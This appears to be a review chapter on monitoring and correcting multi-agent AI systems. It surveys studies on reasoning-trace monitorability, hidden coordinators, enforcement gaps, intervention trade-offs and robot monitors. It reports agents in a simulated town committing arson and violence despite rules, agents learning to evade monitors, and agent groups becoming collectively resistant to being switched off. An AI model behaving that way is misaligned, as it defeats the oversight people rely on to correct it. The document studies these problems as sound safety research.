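A legible agent gets a higher reward for actions that make its real goal look likely to an observer. Suppose an agent that wants a gold apple would step left 80% of the time, and an agent that wants a red apple would do so 20% of the time. A step left then makes gold 80% likely to be the goal. A step forward that both agents would take equally often doesn't help the observer tell which apple the agent wants, even if it is on the shortest route.

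Each team in the experiments had a leader that knew the order of the goals and a follower that had to infer it from the leader's movements. In the first task, the two had to meet at each of six food items to pick it up. Faria and colleagues ran 250 simulations with a legible leader and 250 with an ordinary one on each of seven grid sizes. Teams with a legible leader finished significantly faster on five of the grid sizes and about equally fast on the other two. With a legible leader, the follower recognised the next goal up to one step sooner on grids up to 8 by 8, and about 8 to 17 steps sooner on the three largest grids.

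The second task was to catch seven fleeing prey. On a 10 by 10 grid, teams with a legible leader needed about 90 steps and the others about 113. On the two larger grids, their finishing times did not differ significantly. Faria and colleagues suggest that a leader that spends time signalling also gives the prey more time to group together. They also warn that clear signals may help opponents, and propose that agents switch between legible and direct behaviour as the situation changes.

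A monitor would also benefit from recognizing a worker's goal earlier, but its job is harder than the follower's. The follower only had to work out which goal on a short list came next, while a monitor may be looking for a goal that nobody thought to list. The experiments also used small neural networks trained to move around a grid, not language models.

### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

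The explanation a worker gives in its reasoning trace may be wrong. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how closely the trace reflects what shaped the answer, from monitorability, which is whether a monitor can use the trace to detect a specified behaviour.

A trace can be useful without being faithful. Suppose the payments agent writes that it will skip the duplicate check because the supplier is trustworthy, when the real cause is that its training rewarded speed. The stated reason would be false, but a monitor would still learn that the agent was about to skip the check. A faithful trace may also fail to be useful, if it is too technical for the monitor to judge.

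Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested whether evidence for either property supports the other. In their first study, models looked for security flaws in code, and a jury of three OpenAI models graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For the main model studied, DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model, the jury's grades were right only 42% of the time, while grading every analysis as correct would have been right 53% of the time. Across the three models studied, the jury graded only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

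A human expert with the same material as the jury agreed moderately well with the original human grades, while the jury agreed with either human only slightly more than chance would predict. Missing information therefore doesn't explain the jury's low agreement. In one case, the jury accepted a coherent account of a memory error that could not happen.

To look for signs that the DeepSeek model's stated reasoning was faithful, Li and colleagues altered its internal activity along a direction associated with identifying a flaw. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they altered activity along random directions. This suggests that the stated reasoning has some connection to the answer, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a monitor can fail even when it has all the relevant material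 than that it can fail even when it has a faithful trace.

In the second study, the models answered factual questions after a misleading hint that an expert favoured a wrong option. A monitor had to tell which answers the hint had changed, and it got all 22 cases right. However, a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the result does not show that the reasoning traces helped the monitor. Most of the traces mentioned the expert, but seven tests of the model's internal activity failed to find a specific mechanism for the hint's effect, so it is unclear whether the traces were faithful.

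The two claims therefore need different evidence. To show that a behaviour is monitorable, researchers have to test a particular monitor on new cases and compare it with a simple baseline. To credit the reasoning trace for the monitor's performance, they should also test the monitor without the trace. To show that a trace is faithful, they need evidence that the model's internal activity represents the stated reason and that changing this activity changes the answer. Li and colleagues propose that researchers list every link their conclusion depends on and say whether they tested or assumed each one.

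Monitorability is usually enough for deciding when to step in. Faithfulness matters more when someone uses the trace to explain the behaviour afterwards. By the standard Li and colleagues propose, a university could use the second study's monitor to flag answers swayed by a claim of authority in similar cases, but it could not present the reasoning to students as an account of how the model reached its answer.

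The reasoning a monitor receives may be incomplete or hard to read. Some AI companies release only a summary of a model's reasoning, which may leave out doubts and changes of mind. Training can also make the reasoning less legible. Models reason in ordinary language largely because they learned from human writing, and training them for other goals may favour a more efficient shorthand. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises developers not to reward agents for good scores from a legibility or safety monitor, because the agents could learn to evade it.

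### Whether the others can see the monitor

Workers may know that a monitor exists without knowing its rules, or know its rules without learning why it stepped in in a given case. The Codex reviewer sends the worker its reasons for a denial, and QuadSentinel identifies the rule that an action broke. Behaviour cues could work much less openly. Cui and colleagues warn that a company between a user and a model could insert cues to steer the model's reasoning, and the user would see only the final answer.

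Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, tested what happens when agents don't know that another agent is directing them. Each group had five agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some groups had a visible leader that shared summaries under its own name. Others had a hidden coordinator whose edited messages appeared as anonymous updates to team policy, and the rest had no leader. Half of the groups also received a long set of ethical instructions. Like some monitors, the hidden coordinator could change what other agents read, though it was not a dedicated monitor.

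In 180 of the 365 runs, the groups discussed a scenario in which an automated building made increasingly coercive demands and finally told them to choose someone to send out into the cold. Fukui used 150 of these runs to test his hypotheses and kept the other 30 for exploratory analysis. Agents could speak publicly or write a private monologue. Fukui's "dissociation index" combined the share of private monologue with counts of protective and sexual words. Among groups with the ethical instructions, the index was nearly one standard deviation higher with a hidden coordinator than with a visible leader.

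The clearest difference was in the monologues. The table gives the share of actions that were private in groups with the ethical instructions.

| | Leader or coordinator | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Visible leader | 21.5% | 5.4% |
| Hidden coordinator | 43.7% | 11.2% |
| No leader | – | 6.1% |

The instructions may explain much of this. Fukui told the hidden coordinator that the other agents could not directly see its statements, so it had less reason to speak publicly. The anonymous updates might explain why the other agents also wrote more privately, which the coordinator's instructions would not. An automated system in the scenario was already making threats, so the agents may have taken unexplained policy changes as further threats.

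There was no sign that hiding the coordinator made the agents worse at their work. However, groups reviewing a software specification found each of its three planted errors in at least 98% of runs, which left almost no room for a difference to appear. The review was also a separate task from the discussion, so the experiment cannot show whether the groups that wrote more privately would have done worse work.

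The experiment used only one model, and the index counts keywords, which may not reflect any internal state. Fukui did not plan the comparisons between individual roles in advance. He registered the study after collecting some of the data but before analysing any. His advice to avoid hidden coordinators in safety-critical systems is a reasonable precaution, but the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that hiding a coordinator can change how agents communicate. The experiment did not test whether agents behave differently when they know a monitor's rules or its reasons for stepping in.

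## How a monitor stops or corrects an agent

Suppose a monitor finally connects the card payment for the leaflets to the bank transfer. If the payments agent has not yet sent the transfer, the monitor can block it and no money is lost. If the bank has already moved the £2,400, the monitor can still tell the payments agent not to pay again, or pause it while someone asks the printer for a refund, but getting the money back depends on the printer.

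### From a warning to removal

Mild interventions change only what the monitored agent reads. Stronger ones restrict what it can do or reverse its earlier actions, and the most severe affect every agent that shares its environment or depends on its work.

| Intervention | What it changes | Cost of a mistake | Use after an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a warning | The text the worker reads next | Some distraction, or a good plan abandoned | Can prevent further harm if the worker follows it |
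| Cleaning an observation | The tool result or message the worker receives | The worker loses information it needed | Can correct what the worker believes, but not what it did |
| Blocking an action | Whether one proposed action runs | A delay, or a failed task if there is no other way | Too late for that action, but can stop the next one |
| Rollback | The files or records that the last action altered | Lost work | Restores only what the system controls |
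| Resetting the shared environment | The messages, files or other state that all the agents use | Lost work for every agent | Restores only what the system controls |
| Pausing the worker | Whether the worker continues, while its memory stays intact | A delay for the worker and for any agent waiting for it | Gives someone time to repair the damage |
| Removing the worker | Which agents take part | Loss of the worker's memory and unfinished work | Prevents more harm from that worker, but repairs nothing |

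A warning causes little disruption, partly because the worker can ignore it, but its effect wears off. In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents written guidance before they retried a task they had failed. The share of agents that had not yet broken the guidance fell from 99% at the start to 71% by the fifth tool call and less than half after the thirteenth. A monitor may therefore have to repeat a warning during a long task.

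Cleaning an observation is harder for the worker to resist, because it never sees the original. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, built a monitor that shortens long web pages and tool results before the worker reads them. They found that cleaning too much could make the worker perform worse. It can remove formatting code that looks like clutter but helps the worker navigate a web page, or a mark showing that the text breaks off and there is more to read.

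Rollback can cause further harm after an irreversible action. If the monitor restored the company's records to their state before the transfer, the printer would still have the money, but the records would show invoice 4471 as unpaid. Another agent might then pay for the leaflets a third time. It would be safer to keep the record of the transfer, mark it as a mistake and add the refund when it arrives.

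Resetting the environment leaves the agents unchanged, so they may do the same thing again. Before the Hugging Face incident came to light, OpenAI cleared the agents' original message board without noticing what it was. Anderson points out that the agents eventually set it up again. Pausing or removing the agents would have dealt with the cause, but someone would first have had to realise there was a problem.

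### The gap between detection and enforcement

An alarm does nothing unless something acts on it. For a single check, the chance of stopping a violation is

P(stopped) = P(detected) × P(blocked, if detected).

If a monitor detects 90% of violations and half of its alarms lead to a block, it stops 45% of violations (0.9 × 0.5). Detecting every violation would raise this only to 50%, while blocking after every alarm would raise it to 90%.

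*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) covers agents that review a plan before carrying it out. One step proposes the plan, another criticises it, and a controller (the program that runs the steps in order) decides what happens next. In several popular frameworks for building agents, the controller treats the criticism as advice, so it records a safety flag and carries on. Wang calls this the enforcement gap, and says it exists because developers added these reviews to improve the quality of the work and never meant them to stop anything.

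To measure the gap, Wang planted a harmful step in agents' plans and compared two settings with the same reviewer. In one, the controller only recorded the reviewer's safety flags. In the other, any flag ended the run. On 50 tasks with five commercial models, the harmful goal succeeded in 26% to 58% of runs when flags were advisory and in 0% to 2% when they were binding. The binding flags also halted 4 of 250 harmless runs (1.6%). In all four, the reviewer mistook cautious wording in the plan, such as a reminder to verify the user's permission, for a sign of danger.

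Wang's study is good evidence that a flag should be binding, but weaker evidence about how systems behave in practice. Wang inspected the code of two frameworks, AutoGen and LangChain, and found no standard setting that halts an agent on a safety flag. However, the tests used imitations of the frameworks' control loops, not the frameworks themselves. Developers can add a halt with a little custom code, and nobody has counted how many do. Binding flags also worked less well in the imitations, where they reduced how often the harmful goal succeeded from 74% to 24% for AutoGen and from 83% to 31% for LangChain.

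The formula fits the results only roughly. Wang estimated that the reviewer detected 71% of the harmful steps. By the formula, nearly every attack should succeed without enforcement, but only 48% did in a separate pool of runs that included other models. Wang attributes the difference to agents that halted on their own. By the formula, about 73% of detections would then have stopped the run, which is far from no enforcement. It seems more likely that many attacks failed for unrelated reasons. When flags were binding, 11% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 29% under the formula for a single check, probably because the agents reviewed their plans more than once.

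Binding flags also don't help if the controller can't read them. On a larger set of 200 tasks, the harmful goal still succeeded in 32% of runs with Grok-4.3, whose reviews often contained no clear verdict. Wang trained a small model to decide whether an unclear review should halt the agent. It let 0.7% of attacks through, compared with 2.6% for the same model without the training and 15% for a list of keywords. But for one kind of unclear review, the trained model halted every harmless task. A simpler remedy is to make the reviewer choose from a fixed set of verdicts, and to pause the worker when the reviewer gives none.

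### What happened in Emergence World

The subtitle of Wang's paper presents the enforcement gap as the mechanism behind failures in Emergence World, a simulated town run by the company Emergence AI. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) placed ten agents in the town for 15 days and gave them more than 120 tools. The agents could die if they ran out of energy. They could also vote on proposals, which needed 70% approval and could change the rules or permanently delete an agent. Five versions of the town had the same rules and starting conditions but ran on different models.

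| Agents' model | Survivors out of 10 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No violence, theft or arson, and 98% of votes in favour of proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crime throughout the 15 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson, with every agent dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Little crime, no votes and little coordination |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | A rapid rise in crime, then a plateau |

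The software enforced some of the town's rules. For example, it blocked any attempt to vote outside the town hall, whatever the agent argued. The bans on violence, theft and arson appeared in the agents' instructions and the tool descriptions, but the tools for punching, stealing and burning buildings still worked. Wang is therefore right that enforcement was missing. But an enforcement gap, as Wang defines it, also requires an auditor that raises an alarm and a controller that ignores it, and Akkil and colleagues' account of the town includes no such auditor.

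The lack of enforcement also can't explain why the towns turned out so differently, because none of them had it. The Claude agents had the same working tools for crime but did not use them. The Gemini agents committed crimes throughout and all survived, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes and died. Blocking the criminal tools would have prevented the arson in the Grok town, but perhaps not all of the deaths.

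Wang is more cautious in an appendix, which describes the connection as only an analogy. The paper also draws the analogy inconsistently. One illustration presents the Claude agents' near-unanimous voting as enforcement without diversity, while the appendix presents unanimous voting as a failure of enforcement. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run for each town and make no causal claims about the models. Emergence World therefore adds little to the case for the enforcement gap, which depends on Wang's experiments.

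A monitor that orders a halt should check that the worker has stopped, because a system can record a decision as carried out when nothing has happened. In the mixed town, the agents proposed creating a new agent called Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented. Lux never appeared, but the surviving agents spent several days preparing to welcome it.

### Predicting a failure and starting again

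A monitor can also act before any violation occurs, if it can tell that the work is about to fail. Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) tested this in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, using games where several agents have to share information. They use "rogue agent" to mean one whose confusion or mistakes harm the group's performance, not one with bad intentions.

Their monitor is a small statistical model that does not interpret the agents' messages. A language model gives each possible next word a probability before it chooses one. At the points where a worker names a suspect or an amount, the monitor measures how uncertain the choice was. Its main measure is entropy:

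H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of option i. If a worker gives one suspect a probability of 97% and another 3%, the entropy is about 0.2 bits. If it gives each of them 50%, the entropy is 1 bit. Two related statistics describe how unevenly the probability is spread. The monitor takes the highest value of each measure during the turn, along with the number of turns so far. From some or all of these, it estimates the chance that the group will succeed, having learned from earlier games which patterns came before a failure. If the estimate falls below a set threshold, the monitor intervenes.

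How much the monitor resets depends on what can be undone. In the first game, a detective game, one agent knows what the culprit looks like and the other knows what all the suspects look like. They exchange questions and answers until the first agent accuses someone, which ends the game. Until then they have only shared information, so the monitor can restart the whole game. In a second version, every agent knows all the suspects but only a few facts about the culprit. In the third game, the agents share a stock of fish that doubles each round, up to its original size, and they have to make it last for 12 rounds. Nobody can put back fish already caught, so the monitor erases only the latest discussion and makes the agents hold it again. They don't know about the reset.

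With one reset allowed, the win rates of the three models tested rose by 6 to 11 percentage points in the first version of the detective game and by 4 to 7 points in the second. The largest gain in a detective game was 17 points, for a model with 14 suspects and two resets allowed. The 20-point gain that Barbi and colleagues report as their best result comes from the fishing game, where groups running on Qwen-1.5-110B kept the fish stock alive in 11 of 20 games (55%) instead of 7 (35%). Each percentage has a margin of error of at least 20 points, so the improvement could be chance. The detective results are more reliable because they come from 180 test games, which Barbi and colleagues repeated three or four times.

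They also tried weaker monitors and a narrower reset, using Qwen-2.5-72B in the first detective game.

| | Games won | Average turns, including restarts |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 59.8% | 23.9 |
| Monitor that did worst in validation | 62.0% | 30.6 |
| Second-best monitor | 69.3% | 34.0 |
| Best monitor, one reset | 70.1% | 31.7 |
| Best monitor, two resets | 72.2% | 42.5 |
| Reset of only the confused agent's turn | 56.6% | 20.1 |

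The worst monitor used almost as many turns as the best one with a single reset, but gained about 2 points instead of 10. The extra attempts therefore do not explain most of the benefit, which depends on the monitor choosing the right games to restart. Resetting only the confused agent's turn did not help, probably because the misleading messages were still in the channel, where the agent could read them again.

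Barbi and colleagues examined 50 of the monitor's alarms by hand, using games played by another model. They found a real problem in 38, most often false information that one agent had given the other, and nothing wrong in the remaining 12. A false alarm in a detective game wastes a few turns, but restarting a long software project by mistake could waste days. The method needs past successes and failures to learn from, so it can't help with a task that the agents never complete.

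### Correcting workers as they go

A restart discards good work along with bad. SupervisorAgent, AgentTether and Wink instead let the worker continue, and each uses a different method to keep the monitor from interfering too much or slowing the work down.

In SupervisorAgent, a system built by Lin and colleagues, a simple filter with no language model checks for explicit errors, repetitive behaviour and very long observations. Only when the filter finds one of these is a language model called to read the task and the worker's recent actions and choose a response. It can approve the behaviour, add a hint, rewrite the observation or send another agent to check the facts. The option to approve matters because repetition is sometimes the right approach, for instance when a worker has to page through a long document.

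On 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for AI assistants, the workers solved 50.9% both with and without the supervisor. With it, they used 29.7% fewer tokens, including the supervisor's own, and solved two more of the hardest tasks but two fewer of the medium-difficulty ones. About half of the token savings came from cleaning observations. Without the supervisor's error correction, the workers solved five fewer tasks, and without its hints, four fewer. These differences are small, and SupervisorAgent's main benefit is reducing token use.

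AgentTether begins only after a worker has failed. It links each step of the failed attempt to the earlier steps it relied on and looks for the point where the attempt went wrong. A language model then writes guidance for the next attempt, and a monitor checks whether the worker follows it. If the worker repeats itself, drifts from the task or skips a required correction, the monitor chooses the least disruptive response it can, usually a note at the end of a tool result. If the worker is about to finish too early, the monitor sends it a message as though from the user. The monitor waits between interventions and stops intervening once the worker has made all the expected corrections.

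Zhao and colleagues tested this on 261 simulated customer-service tasks, of which the worker at first failed 123. With up to three more attempts and no help, it completed 53, or 43%. Guidance before each attempt raised this to 74, and live monitoring raised it to 85, or 69%. With live monitoring, the worker completed 16 tasks that it had failed with guidance alone, but failed 5 that it had completed with guidance alone. The only clear gain from live monitoring was in banking, which had the longest tasks and the most rules. These results depend on knowing which attempts failed and being able to try again, but a real bank often can't restart a customer's transaction.

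*Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that monitors coding agents at Meta. The researchers had found that about 29% of the agents' trajectories contained misbehaviour, such as ignoring instructions, getting stuck in loops or using tools incorrectly. Wink reads an agent's trajectory every few steps while the agent keeps working. If Wink finds a problem, it inserts guidance into the conversation, where the agent can see it but the user cannot. The agent never has to wait, but it may have moved on by the time the guidance arrives.

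When Wink intervened once in a conversation, the worker recovered in 91% of cases. A language model judged recovery by checking whether the same problem returned in the next 15 steps and whether the work moved forward, not whether the worker completed the task. The figure has no control group, and Nanda and colleagues noticed that some workers had recovered before late guidance reached them. In a sample of the cases without recovery, they found that the most common reason was that the worker had ignored the guidance (37%).

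Nanda and colleagues got a better estimate of Wink's effect from a 15-day controlled test in which they switched it on for half of the traffic. With Wink, 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% without it. Sessions with Wink also used 5.3% fewer tokens, and engineers had to step in 4.2% less often. These gains are much smaller than the 91% figure might suggest, but they come from thousands of developers doing ordinary work, whereas the other two systems have been tested only on benchmarks.

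None of the three would have stopped the £2,400 transfer. SupervisorAgent and AgentTether intervene after a tool has returned its result, and Wink may intervene several steps later. A company that wants to prevent irreversible mistakes also needs a check that can block an action before it runs.

### Halting a group

Stopping a worker can do damage even if the monitor was right about it. Suppose the monitor pauses the payments agent just after it has sent a transfer but before it has recorded the payment. The invoice still looks unpaid to the records agent, and if the company starts a replacement for the paused agent, the replacement may pay again. Similarly, a coding agent stopped halfway through changing a shared file can leave every other agent with a program that doesn't run.

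A monitor can make stopping a worker less risky by choosing when to do it. Unless the next step is dangerous, the monitor can let the worker finish the current one, so that the records match what has happened. It can tell the agents that depend on the worker about the stop before they act on incomplete information, and leave a note of the unfinished work for whoever takes over. If the danger is too urgent for this, it may be safer to pause the dependent agents as well, although a false alarm would then disrupt more work.

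Agents in a group may not allow a monitor to halt them. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) analyzes mathematically when a single agent would do so. In that setting, an agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose a purchasing agent thinks a deal has an 80% chance of earning its company £10,000 and a 20% chance of losing £10,000. Accepting the deal immediately is worth 0.8 × £10,000 − 0.2 × £10,000 = £6,000 on average. If the agent waits, a manager who can recognise a bad deal will approve only a good one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × £10,000 = £8,000. The agent does better by letting the manager stop it.

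In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) showed that individually corrigible agents can become collectively incorrigible once each takes account of what the others will do. Corrigibility is therefore not compositional, meaning that a group can lack it even when every member has it. The paper identifies conditions under which groups resist correction, but does not show that they always do.

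For example, suppose two companies' agents want the same deal, and the supplier accepts the first order it receives. If both agents order at the same moment, each has an even chance of getting the deal. The table gives the average value to one agent's company.

| | The other agent waits for approval | The other agent orders immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | £4,000 | £0 |
| Order immediately | £6,000 | £3,000 |

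Each agent does better by ordering immediately, whatever the other does, so both skip the approval that either would have waited for if it were acting alone. Each company then gets £3,000 on average instead of £4,000.

Agrawal and colleagues consider correction by humans, so their result does not directly cover a monitor that is itself an agent. In the invented example, though, the agents skip approval to avoid losing time, whether it would come from a human or another agent. The supplier could remove this incentive by refusing any unapproved order and giving both companies the same time to decide.

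## When intervention improves results and when it harms them

A monitor that intervenes can rescue a task that was about to fail or spoil one that was about to succeed. Finding out which happens more often requires running the same tasks with and without the monitor. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues did this on three benchmarks in *The Intervention Paradox* (2026). Their monitor was very good at predicting failure, but on two of the benchmarks its interventions never improved the results and usually made them worse.

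### Recoveries and disruptions

A task run both ways has four possible outcomes. Each letter in the table is the number of tasks, out of N, with that outcome.

| | Fails with the monitor | Succeeds with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without the monitor | A (failure either way) | C (recovery) |
| Succeeds without the monitor | B (disruption) | D (success either way) |

The monitor adds C successes and removes B, so it changes the success rate by (C − B)/N. Vasudev and colleagues rewrite this using three rates:

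- the failure rate without the monitor, p = (A + C)/N
- the recovery rate, r = C/(A + C), which is the share of failing tasks that the monitor rescues
- the disruption rate, d = B/(B + D), which is the share of successful tasks that it spoils.

Recoveries then make up pr of all tasks and disruptions (1 − p)d, which gives

change in success rate = pr − (1 − p)d.

The monitor helps when pr is greater than (1 − p)d. Adding pd to both sides turns this into p(r + d) > d, or

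p > d/(r + d).

If a monitor rescues failing tasks and spoils successful ones at the same rate, it helps only workers that fail more than half the time. If it spoils successful tasks at four times the rate it rescues failing ones, it helps only workers that fail more than 80% of the time. A monitor that helps a weak worker may therefore harm a strong one, which has fewer failures to rescue and more successes to spoil.

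### What happened on three benchmarks

The monitor was a small language model that Vasudev and colleagues trained on 7,636 steps from earlier runs, each labelled by whether its run eventually succeeded. Its AUROC, a standard measure of prediction, was 0.94, where guessing would score 0.5. This means it would rate a random step from a failing run as riskier than a random step from a successful run 94% of the time.

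When the monitor put the chance of failure above 60%, it either rolled back the worker's last action or let it stand and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per task. Vasudev and colleagues tested both responses with the monitor's raw estimates and with estimates they had adjusted to match real failure rates more closely, for four versions in total. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

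| Benchmark | Worker | No monitor | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that need several facts) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 |
| GAIA (research tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 31.1 | 23.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 | 12.2 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
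| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 13.4 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

On HotPotQA and GAIA, no version did better than leaving the worker alone. MiniMax lost 25 to 30 points on HotPotQA and 30 to 35 on GAIA. The GAIA figures are rough because it had only 30 tasks. On ALFWorld, where the workers nearly always failed, the monitor made little difference or helped slightly.

One HotPotQA question asked what year a radio variety show began. Qwen immediately gave the right answer, 1974, but changed it to 2004 after three interventions and a long search. MiniMax often gave no answer because repeated interventions used up its limited steps, and its share of unanswered questions rose from 3% to 46%.

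The number of interruptions doesn't explain why MiniMax's results fell so much more than GLM's. With the raw estimates, the monitor interrupted GLM about 2.5 times per task and MiniMax about 2.8 times. Yet when the monitor responded with rollbacks on HotPotQA, GLM's score didn't drop, while MiniMax's fell by 26 points.

### A pilot test

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring the three rates on 50 to 100 tasks before deploying a monitor, and going ahead only if the failure rate is comfortably above the threshold. They tried this with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks. The worker failed 89% of the time, the recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate was 56%. The threshold was therefore

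0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) ≈ 82%,

and the expected gain was

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.045, or about 4.5 percentage points.

In 1,000 such tasks, the monitor would rescue about 107 of the 890 failures and spoil about 62 of the 110 successes. Recoveries outnumber disruptions because there are so many more failures to rescue, even though the disruption rate (d) is nearly five times the recovery rate (r). The paper blurs this point by describing the ALFWorld gains as cases where d/r is below 1, although d/r was about 4.7 in the pilot.

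In the full run of 202 tasks, intervention improved results, but by less than the pilot suggested. The largest statistically significant gain was 2.8 points, from the version that added warnings based on the raw estimates. Without warnings, Qwen failed about 94% of the tasks, a higher rate than in the pilot. At that failure rate, the pilot's recovery and disruption rates would have produced a gain of about 8 points. But Qwen completed only 8.6% of the tasks even with the warnings, so the monitor can't have rescued more than about 9% of the failures.

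The condition is always true of the tasks used to measure the rates, since it only restates that recoveries outnumbered disruptions. It becomes a prediction when applied to new tasks, where the rates may be different. Harder tasks, for example, raise the failure rate, but their failures may also be harder to correct.

A pilot of 50 tasks is also small. At the ALFWorld rates, it would contain about five recoveries and three disruptions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A loss like MiniMax's would mean about 13 fewer successes. The pilot is therefore good for detecting a disastrous monitor, which Vasudev and colleagues consider its main use, but a company would need far more tasks to confirm a gain of two or three points.

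### Why accurate prediction was not enough

The monitor may have intervened at the wrong times. Vasudev and colleagues tried six alarm thresholds with Qwen on HotPotQA, and the best one still left Qwen 3 points below its unmonitored result. Intervening at random, as often as the monitor did, gave a success rate of 49%, compared with 51% for the monitor at its usual threshold. The researchers also trained monitors more than 20 times as large, but these predicted failure no better, so the experiments couldn't show whether better prediction would have helped.

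A monitor that predicted failure perfectly would intervene only in tasks that were going to fail, so it would never disrupt a success. With d at zero, the gain would be pr. On HotPotQA, the calculated gain was only 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax, because rollback rescued fewer than a fifth of the failing tasks. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have gained 7 to 11 points. That requires a perfect judge and twice the work, and it doesn't help if the first attempt has already sent a payment.

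Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the monitor's accuracy is a secondary factor. This is right about the possible gains, which were small even with perfect prediction, but less convincing about the losses. MiniMax completed about 38% of the HotPotQA tasks with the real monitor and would have completed 68% with a perfect one, so better prediction could have prevented a lot of harm.

A prediction of failure also doesn't show whether intervening would help. A worker that is very likely to fail may be beyond help, in which case intervening only wastes time. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on ALFWorld. They returned to the same point in a run several times and tried continuing, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. Among the points with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting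 in 48%. The two kinds of case were mixed together across the whole range of scores, so no threshold could separate them.

The researchers then trained two monitors on the same information, one to predict failure and the other to predict how well a handover would turn out. On a scale where success is worth 1 and failure −1, before costs, the first monitor's choices fell 0.51 short of the best available results and the second's fell 0.09 short. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when asked, a monitor trained on the results of each option handed over 35% of tasks, and 45% succeeded. A monitor that relied on failure risk handed over 48%, and 37% succeeded. The advantage was much smaller on two sets of reasoning problems, where the only help available was having the same model check its own answer.

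*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2026) reports similar differences with a very mild intervention, which only made the worker look at its surroundings again. On 106 ALFWorld tasks, the extra look rescued 2 and spoiled 6 when the worker's information was correct, but rescued 17 and spoiled 10 when the researchers had secretly given the worker outdated information. A monitor that learned from such paired runs when to intervene raised success on a separate set of tasks from 70.3% to 73.3%, rescuing 11 runs and spoiling 2. However, the researchers had planted a fault in three-quarters of those runs, which probably made intervention more useful than it would be in ordinary work.

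### The same alarms with a better response

The recovery and disruption rates also depend on what happens after an alarm. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) stopped coding agents that seemed likely to fail and had the same model start again. Using the same monitor and alarms, they compared restarting from scratch with letting the agent inspect the code changes from the stopped attempt and keep or discard them.

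Without a monitor, the worker, Qwen3.6-27B, fixed 66.6% of the bugs in the test. Over 500 runs, the percentages Wang and colleagues report for their more sensitive setting equal the following counts.

| | Start from scratch | Earlier changes available |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped runs that would have failed | 114 | 114 |
| Recovered after the restart | 23 | 33 |
| Stopped runs that would have succeeded | 80 | 80 |
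| Lost after the restart | 22 | 7 |
| Final success rate | 66.8% | 71.8% |

Starting from scratch rescued one more run than it spoiled. Keeping the earlier changes rescued 26 more than it spoiled, mostly because the worker could then complete nearly all the runs that the monitor had stopped by mistake. It also lowered the failure rate above which intervention helps from 32% to 10%. The worker's actual failure rate was 33%. Keeping the changes used 44% more tokens than running each task once without a monitor, while starting from scratch used 18% more.

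The gain of 5.2 points exceeds the perfect-predictor limit for two of the three workers on HotPotQA, although this monitor wrongly stopped about a quarter of the successful runs. Vasudev and colleagues' low limits therefore apply to rollbacks on those tasks, not to intervention in general. Wang and colleagues also tested written advice from a stronger model. The advice raised the success rate of a weaker worker, Qwen3.5-9B, by 4.2 points but lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B by 3.2 points.

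### Monitors for robots

When a robot is interrupted, someone may have to put everything back before it can try again. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with simulated robot arms controlled by AI models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The researchers saved the state of the simulation every few steps, then ran a total of 128,340 continuations from the saved states to compare continuing with intervening.

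They measured cost instead of success. In their main comparison, an alarm stops the robot, resets the scene and starts a new attempt. A reset costs 1 unit, and the time for a typical successful attempt costs 0.1. A failing robot that nobody stops carries on until it reaches the time limit and then needs a reset anyway. Stopping it early therefore saves only the remaining time, worth at most about 0.23 units, while a false alarm costs a whole reset and a new attempt. A monitor saves money only if

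false-alarm rate < [p/(1 − p)] × (average saving per failure / cost of a false alarm).

In one of the two main tests, the robot failed 13.7% of the time. A monitor that watched for a lack of movement saved an average of 0.079 units per failure but lost 1.24 units per false alarm. It would therefore do more harm than good if it interrupted more than about 1% of successful attempts, and it interrupted 7.25%. This limit was only 2.0% to 3.3% across the two main tests even for a detector that recognised every failure immediately.

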